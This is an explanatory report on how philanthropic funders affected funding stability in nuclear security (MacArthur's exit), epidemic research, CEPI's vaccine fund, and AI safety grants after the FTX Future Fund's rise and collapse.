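The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why MacArthur didn't change its goal and keep funding the work that was succeeding. The association has the stronger argument. The evaluation gave MacArthur a good reason to abandon an ambitious target, but it also found that the grants were doing some good, so it was a weak basis for leaving the field altogether.

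The evaluation may not have been the whole reason, though. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* says that all four of the original bets were meant to end, and that the president who launched them left in 2019. Hewlett's nuclear initiative, which began in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, was also meant to be temporary, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), but the foundation didn't set an end date at the start. A time limit is of little use to grantees if they don't know the date. MacArthur's programme did have a timetable, but it ended earlier than planned.

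The timing was also poor, because the main funder of this work left as the need for it was rising. Krepon complained in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the exit came when Washington's relations with both Beijing and Moscow were frayed and arms control had never been harder. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year after the announcement, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

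#### What the final grants did

MacArthur spent about $30 million on a last round of grants, which it called a capstone. At roughly $10 million a year over three years, this was between half and two thirds of what it had been giving. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives the breakdown for most of it:

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees |
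|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for core organisations | $12.8 million | 10 |
| Bringing new people and groups into the field | $5.5 million | 13 |
| Research that questions nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 |
| Security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 |

Half of this money helped ten established organisations through the change, and nearly half of them found at least some replacement funding. Most still doubted they could carry on as before. These findings come largely from interviews for an evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, and grantees may have held back criticism because they were still spending its money.

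MacArthur's spending on newcomers is harder to defend. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave it, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had paid to bring people into a field that was about to shrink because MacArthur was leaving it. NIH's labs made a similar mistake when they took on trainees for posts that would disappear when the boom ended.

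The losses were large for individual organisations. The Arms Control Association had been getting $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget. John Tierney told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that it had also been one of the larger beneficiaries. Toma called MacArthur a "keystone" because it also supported groups that had few other major funders, and she predicted a huge and perhaps irreversible loss of expertise. She made that prediction while trying to attract new donors, and nobody seems to have counted the departures, so it is unknown how much expertise was lost.

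#### Who stepped in

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf, started a nuclear programme in December 2021 because MacArthur, a large donor to the field, was leaving after a change of priorities. Longview expected to grant up to $10 million at first. Toma took this to mean about $10 million a year, and calculated that the field would be only $5 million a year short after 2023. But in December 2022 Longview changed its announcement to say that the sum was still to be determined, as it was looking for new funders. It didn't explain the change further, though the update came a month after FTX collapsed.

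A more organised response came in April 2025, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview and two other funders set up a consortium to distribute $10.2 million over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 winners, who shared $5.44 million. The promising proposals totalled more than $68 million, over twelve times as much, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. The consortium held a second call in spring 2026.

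Carnegie is now the field's largest philanthropic funder. It announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations on the same day in January 2026, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) shows that eight of these grants were its contributions to the consortium's projects. The two announcements total about $10.7 million when those eight grants are counted only once. That figure isn't a total for the field, because it excludes other funders and any later grants. Still, MacArthur alone used to give $15 million to $20 million a year, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* says that MacArthur's money was "never fully replaced".

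MacArthur has not run short of money. In August 2026 it published *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*, and its current Big Bets include one on AI. The US government is unlikely to replace the lost philanthropic funding for nuclear security. Its civilian budget for reducing nuclear risks, about $2.3 billion a year, faces proposed cuts. If Congress accepts them, public and philanthropic funding for this work will have fallen within a few years of each other.

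## Did foundations offset the rise and fall of epidemic research money?

Foundations probably did little to offset the swings in epidemic research money, mainly because they gave much less than governments. When they increased their giving in 2017 and 2018, governments other than the United States were increasing theirs too. In 2023, foundations made up for most of a fall in other funding for neglected diseases such as malaria, but those are a different category from epidemic threats. Most of the foundation money came from the Gates Foundation.

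### Ebola and Marburg research

The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa around the end of 2013 infected almost 30,000 people and killed over 11,000. In *Ebola research funding*, Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016) added up research grants for Ebola and the related Marburg virus from 1997 to April 2015. The grants totaled $1.035 billion, and 42% of that dated from 2014 and the first months of 2015. Public funders gave 73.1% of the total and philanthropic funders gave 6.3%. The rest was joint funding, nearly all of it from the European Commission and a trade association of drug companies.

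The team took its data from the websites and databases of large funders in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and at least two members reviewed each grant. They adjusted for inflation and left out grants of unclear size. They also left out companies' own spending because companies don't publish it. Philanthropy's share of all research spending was therefore probably below 6.3%. The team appears to have assigned each grant to the year of its award. A five-year grant made in 2014 would then count entirely in 2014, which would make the surge look steeper and shorter than it was for the laboratories spending the money.

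Foundations gave $65.1 million over the 18 years, including $52.7 million from Gates and $11.1 million from Wellcome. During the outbreak, all funders together awarded $337 million a year. If the foundations had saved everything they gave and spent it once the outbreak ended, they could have kept research funding at its outbreak level for about ten weeks, so better timing would have changed little. In terms of the covariance test, a funder can reduce the swing in a field's total funding by no more than the swing in its own giving.

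Funding had jumped before, from $5.2 million in 2002 to $19.4 million in 2003, and from $16.5 million in 2006 to $45.7 million in 2007. Outbreaks don't explain these jumps well. For the years before the West African outbreak, Fitchett and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between Ebola cases and research funding, statistically indistinguishable from zero. American fears of bioterrorism may explain more, since NIH supplied 63% of the money. A foundation that wanted to offset these swings would have had to follow US politics as well as Ebola outbreaks.

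#### How much of the surge needed an outbreak?

Some research is possible only during an outbreak, so part of the surge was sensible. The grants break down as follows, in yearly averages.

| Type of research | 1997–2013 | January 2014–April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | $26.1 million | $61.0 million |
| Clinical trials | $6.9 million | $161.7 million |
| Product development | $0.1 million | $56.3 million |
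| Public health research | $1.6 million | $58.2 million |
| Projects across several fields | $0.7 million | none |
| Total | $35.3 million | $337.1 million |

Clinical trials account for about half of the increase. People usually defend such a surge by saying that a vaccine or drug must be tested in patients, or people at risk of infection, to show that it works. Barnsley points out in *R&D funding for infectious diseases needs to become less reactive* that outbreaks leave only a narrow window for these late-stage trials. One company's drug trial in Liberia stopped because it could not recruit enough people.

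But most of the trial money, $153 million in 2014 and early 2015, went to phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, usually in healthy volunteers, and don't need an outbreak. Later phases received $56 million, and operational research, which studies how to run the response, received $48 million. Those two kinds of work clearly needed an outbreak, and together they received about a quarter of all the research money. Funders could have paid for much of the rest in quieter years. Instead, efficacy trials of a vaccine didn't begin until February 2015, about 14 months after the outbreak's estimated start.

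This was an opportunity for a funder willing to wait, but the phase 1 trials alone cost more than twice what foundations had given to the whole field since 1997.

### What the G-FINDER surveys add

Fitchett and colleagues counted research funding only up to April 2015, before it could fall. The best source for later years is G-FINDER, an annual survey of research funders by the think tank Impact Global Health (formerly Policy Cures Research). It measures disbursements and includes company spending.

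Funding for emerging infectious diseases, the survey's name for epidemic threats, rose every year from $178 million in 2014 to $886 million in 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US infectious disease funding up fourfold since 2014, report finds*. The 2018 figure was 14% above the previous year's, which implies a 2017 total of about $777 million.

This steady climb hides booms and busts in funding for individual diseases. Policy Cures Research's *Amidst COVID-19, Disease X looms and more cross-cutting R&D funds needed* (2020) describes how Ebola accounted for nearly all the growth until 2016, after which its funding fell as the outbreak waned. Funding for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can harm unborn children, rose from $6 million in 2015 to $243 million in 2017. In 2018, Zika funding began to fall, while a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stopped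 the decline in Ebola funding.

Funding appears steadier when measured across a broader category of diseases. *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* covers public and philanthropic grants for all infectious diseases between 2000 and 2017, and the yearly total stayed between $4.1 billion and $8.4 billion. A vaccine group that can switch from Ebola to Zika may see its funding follow this broader total, but swings in funding for a single disease matter more to a specialist who can't switch.

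#### Who paid

The headline figures separate public from non-public money, but don't show how much of the non-public money came from foundations and how much from companies each year. For 2014, Medical Xpress (2015) reports that funders spent $165 million on Ebola, and that the US government's $101 million was 86% of the public part. Public funders therefore gave about $117 million, and foundations and companies together gave about $48 million.

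Philanthropy appears to have supplied at most about a tenth of epidemic research money from 2014 to 2018. The US government supplied 61% of all the money, according to Policy Cures Research, and 80% of the public money, according to *Keep focus on emerging infections, Disease X*, so public funders gave about 76% of the total. American drug companies gave roughly another 13%, which leaves about 11% for foundations and foreign companies combined. This split is rough because the percentages may not cover exactly the same set of grants.

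Other governments and the major philanthropic funders increased their commitments in 2017 and 2018, while total funding was rising, so their giving was procyclical by the definition used here. Part of the increase came from the creation of CEPI, an international vaccine fund, and from interest in "Disease X", the name for an unknown pathogen that might cause a pandemic.

By 2017 the West African outbreak was over and its research money was declining, so foundations were funding preparedness between panics, when it most needs money. But governments were also funding it then, so foundations added to the upswing instead of filling a gap.

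### The fall after COVID-19

COVID-19 raised funding far above anything in the earlier series. The newest figures, for 2024, come from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The secretariat is a temporary body that tracks progress towards having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat. According to its announcement of an earlier edition of its scorecard, funding for research on treatments peaked at $2.0 billion in 2021.

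Research funding for COVID-19 fell by 18% in 2024, or $318 million, to about $1.5 billion. Funding for the other priority diseases already on the scorecard fell by 29%. The 29% figure somewhat overstates the real cut, because the largest drop, $60 million for mosquito-borne chikungunya, is partly due to a change in which organisations answered the survey.

Spending on platform technologies, which researchers can adapt to many different pathogens, rose by $150 million, or 21%, in 2024, after an even larger increase the year before. The 2024 increase offset nearly half of the fall in COVID-19 research funding, and it supported work that outbreak-driven budgets tend to leave out. But the US government was the largest funder of vaccine, treatment and test platforms alike, and the Gates Foundation was a distant second in vaccine platforms. So the most useful countercyclical money that year came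 mainly from a government, the kind of funder usually blamed for the cycle of panic and neglect.

The increase in funding didn't last. In August 2025 BARDA, the US agency that funds medical defences against health emergencies, terminated 22 research projects based on mRNA, the technology behind several COVID-19 vaccines. The cuts were listed at $500 million, though this is probably the most the contracts could have paid rather than what the agency would have spent.

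#### Dependence on a few funders

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat warns that progress relies on a small number of funders, which makes preparedness "unstable and unsustainable". Its main worry is the US government, which was the largest funder of research on ten of the thirteen diseases in the 2024 data.

| Disease | US government's share of research money, 2024 | Lowest possible concentration index |
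|---|---|---|
| Lassa fever | 97% | 0.94 |
| Ebola | 86% | 0.74 |
| COVID-19 | 55% | 0.30 |
| Mpox | 37% | 0.14 |

The *concentration index* is the sum of all funders' squared shares, so it is 1 for a single funder and near 0 for many small ones. Squaring the American share alone gives the minimum, because other funders can only add to it. Lassa fever research is very close to having a single funder. These figures may understate the role of foundations, since foundations also pay into general funds such as CEPI that aren't tied to one disease. Even so, a field can depend as heavily on one government as on one billionaire, and the secretariat found no other government stepping in as the United States withdrew.

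Companies overtook the US government as the largest funder for mpox and for H5N1 bird flu, both of which were spreading at the time. The secretariat welcomes their involvement but notes that company money has tended to rise and fall with outbreaks. H5N1 research received only about $50 million in 2024, similar to what funders were spending on two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, before COVID-19.

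### Neglected diseases in 2023

The clearest case of foundations offsetting a fall comes from neglected diseases, which include malaria, tuberculosis and many parasitic infections. These diseases persist mainly in poorer countries, where companies have little chance of making a profit. They cause illness every year, so research money has less reason to surge and collapse as it does for Ebola. We can therefore learn something from them about how foundations respond to government cuts, but not much about how they respond to panic.

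Funders spent about $4.17 billion on neglected-disease research in 2023, almost the same as the year before. According to the *G-FINDER 2024 Executive summary* (2025), public funding fell by $103 million, or 4%, to its lowest level since 2015, and company funding also fell. Philanthropic funding rose by $125 million to $929 million, offsetting most of the decline, at least for that year.

Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that the Gates Foundation supplied 83% of the philanthropic money. That is about $770 million, more than 18% of all neglected-disease research funding. If Gates had cut its spending by just over 13%, the field would have lost as much as it did from all the world's governments combined. The stability of funding in 2023 therefore depended on one foundation being able and willing to spend more.

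A single year also can't show that the foundation was responding to the cuts, since it may have planned the increase long before. Grantees benefited either way, but if the timing was a coincidence, it gives little reason to expect the same help next time. The foundation also supported the project behind the survey's earlier report, Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2023), though there is no sign that this affected the figures.

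### Does crisis money come from other diseases?

If funders pay for outbreak research by taking money from other research, the surge is partly a transfer. A foundation that does the same could destabilise the fields it takes money from, even if it appears generous to outbreak research.

The figures for 2014 give this objection little support. G-FINDER then counted Ebola as a neglected disease, and Ebola accounted for the entire $150 million increase in the neglected-disease total that year. Medical Xpress reported that funding for everything else fell by $14 million, or 0.4%. Even if all of that money had moved to Ebola, it would have covered less than a tenth of Ebola's $165 million. Doubell was right to worry, in *Ebola funding boost hides ongoing decline in neglected disease R&D*, that a record total could conceal a fall elsewhere. But if the decline was already under way, Ebola can't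 have been its only cause.

COVID-19 was a much harder test, but funding for neglected diseases didn't collapse then either. Press releases from Policy Cures Research describe it as stable in 2019, stable in 2020 "despite COVID-19 pressures", and stagnant in the following year's data. Funding fell by 10% in 2022, which the group's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) attributes mostly to inflation. The plateau began before the pandemic, so COVID-19 probably doesn't explain all of the lost growth.

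However, budgets do not capture all diversion. A malaria laboratory may receive its whole grant and still produce very little malaria research if its staff spend a year on coronavirus tests. Losing staff time like this could matter more to a small field than losing a few per cent of its money, and it would not appear in a survey of funders.

### The limits of a foundation's budget

Research is a small part of what donors spend on health in poorer countries. Total development aid for health fell from a record $80.3 billion in 2021 to $38.4 billion in 2025, according to estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, reported in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025).

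The institute's researchers have since lowered their estimate of the 2025 cut from 21% to 12%, in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). If the 2024 figure still holds, a 12% cut would put 2025 funding at about $43 billion. They estimate a further fall of 5% in 2026.

Some of the decline since 2021 is due to the end of emergency spending on COVID-19, but aid has also fallen below its pre-pandemic level. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that governments' direct health aid will be 63% below its 2022 peak, at a level last seen in 2008. The OECD expects the cuts to continue until at least 2028.

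No foundation could replace this money. The Gates Foundation's *Annual report 2025* lists $8.47 billion in charitable support for all causes, including those in the United States. Even if every dollar had been new money for global health, it would have covered less than a quarter of the fall since 2021. In 2026 Gates raised its health contributions by an estimated $249 million, which offset about a sixth of the combined cuts by the United Kingdom ($891 million) and the United States ($668 million). Gates was already the second-largest source of health aid after the US government, so no bigger foundation existed to cover the rest.

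Whether Gates's funding moved in the opposite direction to governments' also depends on which money one counts. Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* reports that the foundation's new grants, across all causes, fell from $5.4 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025, the year when governments were making their deepest cuts. Award totals vary a lot from year to year, so this may not signal a retreat. But the 17% fall meant that less new grant money was available from Gates to organisations that lost government funding that year.

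## What changed when Gates and Wellcome helped to found a standing vaccine fund?

The Gates Foundation and Wellcome were too small to offset the swings in government spending on epidemic research, but they could help build an institution that governments would pay for between outbreaks. In 2017 they helped found the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development for diseases that might cause epidemics. Private donors have paid for a substantial part of CEPI's ordinary work, while governments paid for almost all of its expansion during COVID-19.

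### From Ebola to CEPI

In July 2015, as the West African Ebola epidemic was fading, two vaccine scientists and Wellcome's director, Jeremy Farrar, called for an international fund for vaccines that companies had little commercial reason to develop. Their paper, *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015), argued that promising vaccines were stalling between the laboratory and the first human trials. Researchers had tested at least seven Ebola vaccines in monkeys by 2009, but only one had reached a phase 1 trial before the epidemic, and nobody took it further. Farrar later said that collecting the missing safety data had used up 9 to 12 months of the epidemic (Nature News, *Billion-dollar project aims to prep vaccines before epidemics hit*, 2017).

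Plotkin and colleagues wanted the fund to start with at least $2 billion, half from governments and half from foundations and industry. It would take vaccines through early human trials and pay for small stockpiles, leaving the large final trials to drug companies. By their figures, developing a new vaccine costs $500 million to $1 billion or more, and only about 7% of projects that reach the preclinical stage lead to a licensed product. So $2 billion, a quarter of what the Ebola response had cost by then, could have made a number of vaccines ready for emergency use, but it would not have been enough to get many licensed.

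The proposal had no funding. Adel Mahmoud, one of its authors, said in Princeton SPIA's *Global Vaccine-Development Fund Could Save Thousands of Lives, Billions of Dollars* (2015) that the conversation with philanthropists and governments about funding had still to happen. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* says the idea had long circulated but gained real momentum from a meeting that the World Health Organization hosted in Oslo in October 2015. *Vaccines as Epidemic Insurance* gives more weight to a set of expert reviews of the Ebola response, which criticized the lack of a vaccine at the start and the decision by two companies to shelve theirs as the epidemic ended. The plans came together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016, and CEPI launched there a year later. Its founders were the governments of India and Norway, the Gates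 Foundation, Wellcome and the Forum.

CEPI (2017) announced $460 million at the launch. Gates and Wellcome each pledged $100 million over five years, together a little over two fifths of the total. Japan pledged about $125 million over five years and Norway about $120 million, while Germany contributed $10.6 million for 2017 alone. CEPI invited research proposals the same day, starting with vaccines against Lassa fever, Nipah virus and MERS.

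### Who paid for the base and who paid for the surge

CEPI raises money in five-year rounds. It publishes a strategy, estimates the cost, and asks donors for pledges. Some donors pledge before the main fundraising event and others long after it, and many governments promise money for only part of the five years. The first round had a target of $1 billion, which CEPI hoped to reach by the end of 2017. By early 2020 it had raised about $760 million.

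Then COVID-19 arrived, and CEPI ran an emergency programme alongside its ordinary one. Its investor table of 29 April 2026 separates the two.

| CEPI's income, 2017–2021 | Total | Private and philanthropic donors | Governments | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core programme | $789 million | $188 million | $601 million | 24% |
| COVID-19 programme | $1,323 million | $49 million | $1,274 million | 4% |
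| Both | $2,112 million | $237 million | $1,875 million | 11% |

Foundations helped to pay for the fund's regular work, and governments paid for the surge in spending during the crisis. This is a sensible division of labour, since a foundation can commit to unglamorous work for years, but only governments can find over a billion dollars quickly. The surge was much larger than the regular funding, however. A standing fund can keep work going between crises and still become one of the channels for panic spending when a crisis comes.

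The $188 million is less than the $200 million that Gates and Wellcome pledged in 2017, even though it includes money from every other private donor. Gates and Wellcome may have paid some of their pledges later, or directed some of the money to COVID-19. Five-year pledges also don't guarantee an even income. Of the $211 million that CEPI recorded in contributions for 2019, $20 million came from Gates, a fifth of its pledge, but only $0.1 million came from Wellcome. Norway contributed $82 million, probably because CEPI had begun borrowing against Norway's later payments.

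In the second round, from 2022 to 2026, private donors gave about 17% of the total. If most of that was the $300 million that Gates and Wellcome pledged, the whole round came to about $1.8 billion. On that estimate, government funding fell by roughly $400 million between rounds while private funding rose by about $60 million. Private donors would therefore have offset about 15% of the fall, which would make them weak stabilizers.

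Leaving out the emergency programme changes the result. Government support for the core programme was $601 million in the first round and, on the same assumption, well over $1 billion in the second. Private giving also rose, so it was procyclical. The comparison that includes the emergency programme is more favourable to the foundations and seems fairer to them, because a vaccine developer that expanded during COVID-19 has to find money for its staff afterwards, whatever the donors called the programme. But that comparison rests on two five-year totals, and the size of one is a guess.

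### The 2022 round

Gates and Wellcome each pledged $150 million to CEPI in January 2022, two months before the fundraising summit in London. Together, they pledged 50% more than they had in 2017, without adjusting for inflation. When they announced the pledges, they called on governments to help CEPI reach its target of $3.5 billion.

CEPI's *Global community comes together in support of 100 Days Mission* (2022) puts the summit's pledges at $1.535 billion, only 44% of the target. That total includes $236 million left over from CEPI's COVID-19 work, according to Ravelo's *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* (2022). New pledges came to about $1.3 billion, and 23% of that came from the foundations. Japan pledged $300 million, as much as the two foundations combined, and the United Kingdom pledged £160 million ($211 million). Canada and Saudi Arabia, which had earlier given $89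 million and $150 million, pledged nothing at the summit.

CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, told Ravelo that he had expected only a partial payment on the day. Several donors couldn't yet announce anything, and some had pledged for less than five years and might extend. The United States, for instance, promised $150 million over three years, and Congress separately approved another $100 million. Hatchett also thought research was harder to sell to donors than medicines, because a donor who buys medicines knows what they will get.

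These explanations are reasonable, and more money did come later. Still, COVID-19 had been killing people for two years, which gave donors a vivid reminder of why vaccines matter. One explanation is that preparedness had to compete with the many other appeals the pandemic had produced. Jaume Vidal of Health Action International, a campaign group, pointed to this competition for both money and political attention. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, was about to ask the same governments for $18 billion. A crisis that draws attention to a problem can therefore raise overall spending on it without doing much for the organisation that prepares for the next crisis.

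### The round for 2027 to 2031

CEPI estimates that its third strategy will cost $3.6 billion, only slightly more than its target in 2022 and probably less after inflation. In February 2026 it said it had secured $1.1 billion and was seeking the other $2.5 billion. Ravelo (2026), in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, explains that the $1.1 billion combined money carried over from earlier funding, including from Gates and Wellcome, with early pledges from Germany. The carried-over money gives CEPI some security at the start of the round, but it is weak evidence of how willing donors are to give now.

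The April table showed new money only from Germany and the United Kingdom. Further pledges followed in May and September.

- The European Union committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, which keeps its support at the existing annual level, so about half of it belongs to the new round. Singapore pledged $12 million for 2027 to 2030 (CEPI (2026) announced both in Geneva).
- Norway pledged 1 billion kroner ($106 million) and the United Kingdom up to £100 million ($134 million), while Ethiopia promised to continue its support without naming a sum, in an announcement by CEPI (2026) at the UN General Assembly.

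Excluding Ethiopia, the May and September pledges add less than $300 million to the new round, about an eighth of what CEPI was seeking, three months before it began. The British figure may include the $27 million already listed in the April table. Neither Gates nor Wellcome appears to have announced a new pledge by then.

| Donor | At the 2017 launch | By the 2022 summit | New pledges for 2027–2031, by late September 2026 |
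|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and Wellcome | $200 million | $300 million | none found |
| Norway | $120 million | $111 million | $106 million |
| United Kingdom | none | $211 million | up to $134 million |
| Singapore | none | $15 million | $12 million |

Norway's government is the steadiest donor in the table. It has pledged about the same amount each time, although inflation has reduced the value. The foundations could still match or exceed their 2022 pledge, even if they announce it late. A late announcement would, however, be a change from the first two rounds, when their money came at the beginning.

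The pledges arrived while an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CEPI began responding within days of the outbreak becoming an international emergency, and it credits its earlier investments for that speed. It is backing five possible vaccines. They are still in development, which shows how much of the original plan remains unfinished, though CEPI never promised a vaccine for every virus and Bundibugyo was not among its first targets.

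### Would governments have paid anyway?

A foundation that gives $100 million and persuades governments to give $300 million has brought a field $400 million, though its own accounts show only the first $100 million. If its early money also made governments more willing to pay in quiet years, it could steady the field's funding more than the variance test indicates, because that test treats other donors' giving as fixed.

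Governments gave $601 million to CEPI's core programme in its first five years, or about $3.20 for every private dollar. That ratio is an upper limit on what the foundations drew in, because it assumes that governments would otherwise have given CEPI nothing. If a tenth of the government money depended on the foundations, each private dollar brought in 32 cents of government money.

The order of events is some evidence of a larger effect. The founders called on other governments to join, and several did, including Canada, Australia, Belgium and the United Kingdom. Germany's contribution grew from $10.6 million to about $90 million. As governments joined, the private share of the core programme fell from over 40% at the launch to 24% by the end of 2021.

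Going first plausibly mattered because no government wants to back a fund that never becomes large enough to be useful. With nearly half of the first target already promised, governments had less reason to worry about that.

But foundations would usually commit money before governments even if they influenced nobody, because a board can approve a five-year pledge while a government waits for its next budget. Some of the later money was also being arranged before CEPI opened. At the launch, Germany was already planning further payments, India was settling the size of a significant contribution, and the European Commission intended to fund joint projects. Japan and Norway each pledged more that same day than either foundation did.

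Governments had shelved Ebola vaccines for years before the 2014 epidemic, so we can't assume that they would have funded CEPI without some push. The epidemic itself may have been enough of one. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* puts the epidemic's economic and social cost at over $53 billion.

The later rounds also give some evidence against the idea that foundation pledges bring in government money. In 2022 Gates and Wellcome pledged early and lobbied openly for $3.5 billion, but governments gave too little for CEPI to raise even half of it. In 2026 Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and others pledged without waiting for a new foundation pledge. Britain offered less than before, but it was cutting health aid generally, so the absence of Gates and Wellcome probably wasn't the reason. Established donors seem not to need a foundation to lead them,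 though they may have needed one in 2017.

The foundations probably helped most by getting CEPI started sooner and on a larger scale. Without them, the launch would have had about $256 million, nearly half of it from Japan and spread over five years. When COVID-19 appeared three years later, CEPI already had a staff, a board and agreements with vaccine developers, and could invest early in the Moderna, Novavax and Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccines. If the founders had waited for governments to provide the whole $1 billion, CEPI might not have been ready. The evidence that the foundations increased total government funding is much weaker.

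### Influence without votes

Critics of large foundations say that a few unelected people can steer public policy by being the first to pay. In a joint investigation in 2022, for example, Politico and the German newspaper Die Welt argued that the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, CEPI and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, had taken on much of the international response to COVID-19 without the accountability that governments face. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, accepted in his 2023 annual letter that its money and connections give it influence that many others lack. He defended using that influence where it could save lives, and said that the foundation responds to the world's priorities rather than setting them.

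CEPI's constitution gives donors less power than its early advocates wanted. Plotkin and colleagues had proposed giving donors' representatives most of the board's votes. Instead, CEPI's donors, including governments, nominate four board members, and eight others are independent. The donors' council must also approve any single investment above $100 million. Gates and Wellcome sit on this council but don't hold a majority.

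Suzman's reply is only partly convincing, however, because founders have more influence than their formal votes suggest. They can shape an institution's first priorities and rules before most of its eventual donors arrive. A foundation that helps create a body through which governments later spend money therefore has some part in deciding what those governments pay for. That influence is easier to defend in this case because independent reviews of the Ebola response had also recommended the fund's purpose.

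The sharpest dispute over CEPI's rules concerned drug companies. The original policy required affordable prices and included specific measures to enforce them. CEPI removed several of those measures in December 2018, after Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer and Takeda objected. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was among the strongest critics of the change. CEPI replied that manufacturers could not work under the old terms and that it remained committed to fair access. In 2022, campaigners were still worried about access and the secrecy of CEPI's contracts, though Vidal told Ravelo that civil society still believed in CEPI's mission.

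### A donor with a closing date

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over the following twenty years and close at the end of 2045. The foundation had expected to continue for decades after its founders' deaths. It should give more until it closes, since it no longer has to preserve its capital, and it could in principle spend faster when governments cut back.

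If CEPI keeps to five-year rounds, the 2042 to 2046 round will be the first that Gates cannot support to the end. CEPI therefore has far more warning than MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees. Gates and Wellcome pledged equal amounts in both completed rounds, so based on the 2022 to 2026 figures, CEPI would need to find about 8% of its income elsewhere to replace Gates's money. Research on neglected diseases would lose more because it depends much more heavily on Gates.

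## What did the FTX Future Fund's rise and collapse do to AI safety?

The FTX Future Fund committed about $30 million to AI safety in 2022 and collapsed before the end of the year. Some of its grantees never got their money, and others had to give it back. Open Philanthropy, the donor best placed to fill the gap, had by then lost about half its assets. Part of the harm came from the fund's rise, which drew newcomers into the field and led other donors to expect far more money than arrived.

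The fund belonged to the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and most of its money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

### A fund built for speed

The fund opened on 28 February 2022. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year and said the fund could in principle manage up to $1 billion. By mid-June, according to a fund update, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million of the money. The commonly cited figure of about $30 million for AI safety includes grants from later that summer.

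Future Fund staff chose some projects themselves and picked others from an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks. They also tried *regranting*, which means giving outsiders a budget and letting them decide what to support. Most of the AI grants came from regranting.

| How the fund found the project | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
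| Open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, about $4 million |

The AI figure for staff is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total, so it is approximate.

The fund began with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by early April. Each had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away, and the budgets expired after about six months. Staff checked regrantors' recommendations for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, and paid them more if it later directly supported a project they had found.

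This gave regrantors good reasons to find new projects quickly. When the FTX Future Fund announced the scheme, it also said it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that already got money from the usual donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The scheme seems to have worked as intended. Staff thought they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects, and judged them about as good as the fund's other grants. But a project known to only one donor has no obvious other source of money if that donor disappears.

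### Newcomers

Nearly half of the grants in the June figures (119 of 262) were below $50,000, and together they came to only about $2 million. Many of these paid for people to enter a field or learn its skills. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer study or research, mostly on AI safety. The fund also provided up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for as many as 100 students.

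The fund's quick decisions could change careers. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, which let him choose it over a law firm's offer that was about to expire. Getting a decision in three days instead of three months may determine whether someone with another job offer takes a grant, while for an established laboratory it is a convenience.

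The doubling of the NIH budget had shown the danger of training people for posts that nobody has promised to fund. The Future Fund did this on a much smaller scale, and a student loses far less from a summer grant that leads nowhere than from a wasted doctorate. The fund also made some larger grants that could support several people for longer, including $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) in Cornell's mathematics department. It is unknown how many people changed jobs because they expected further grants.

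### What other donors expected

The fund also changed what its peers were willing to pay for. Berger (2024), Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that his organization had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. He called this forecast very wrong in hindsight.

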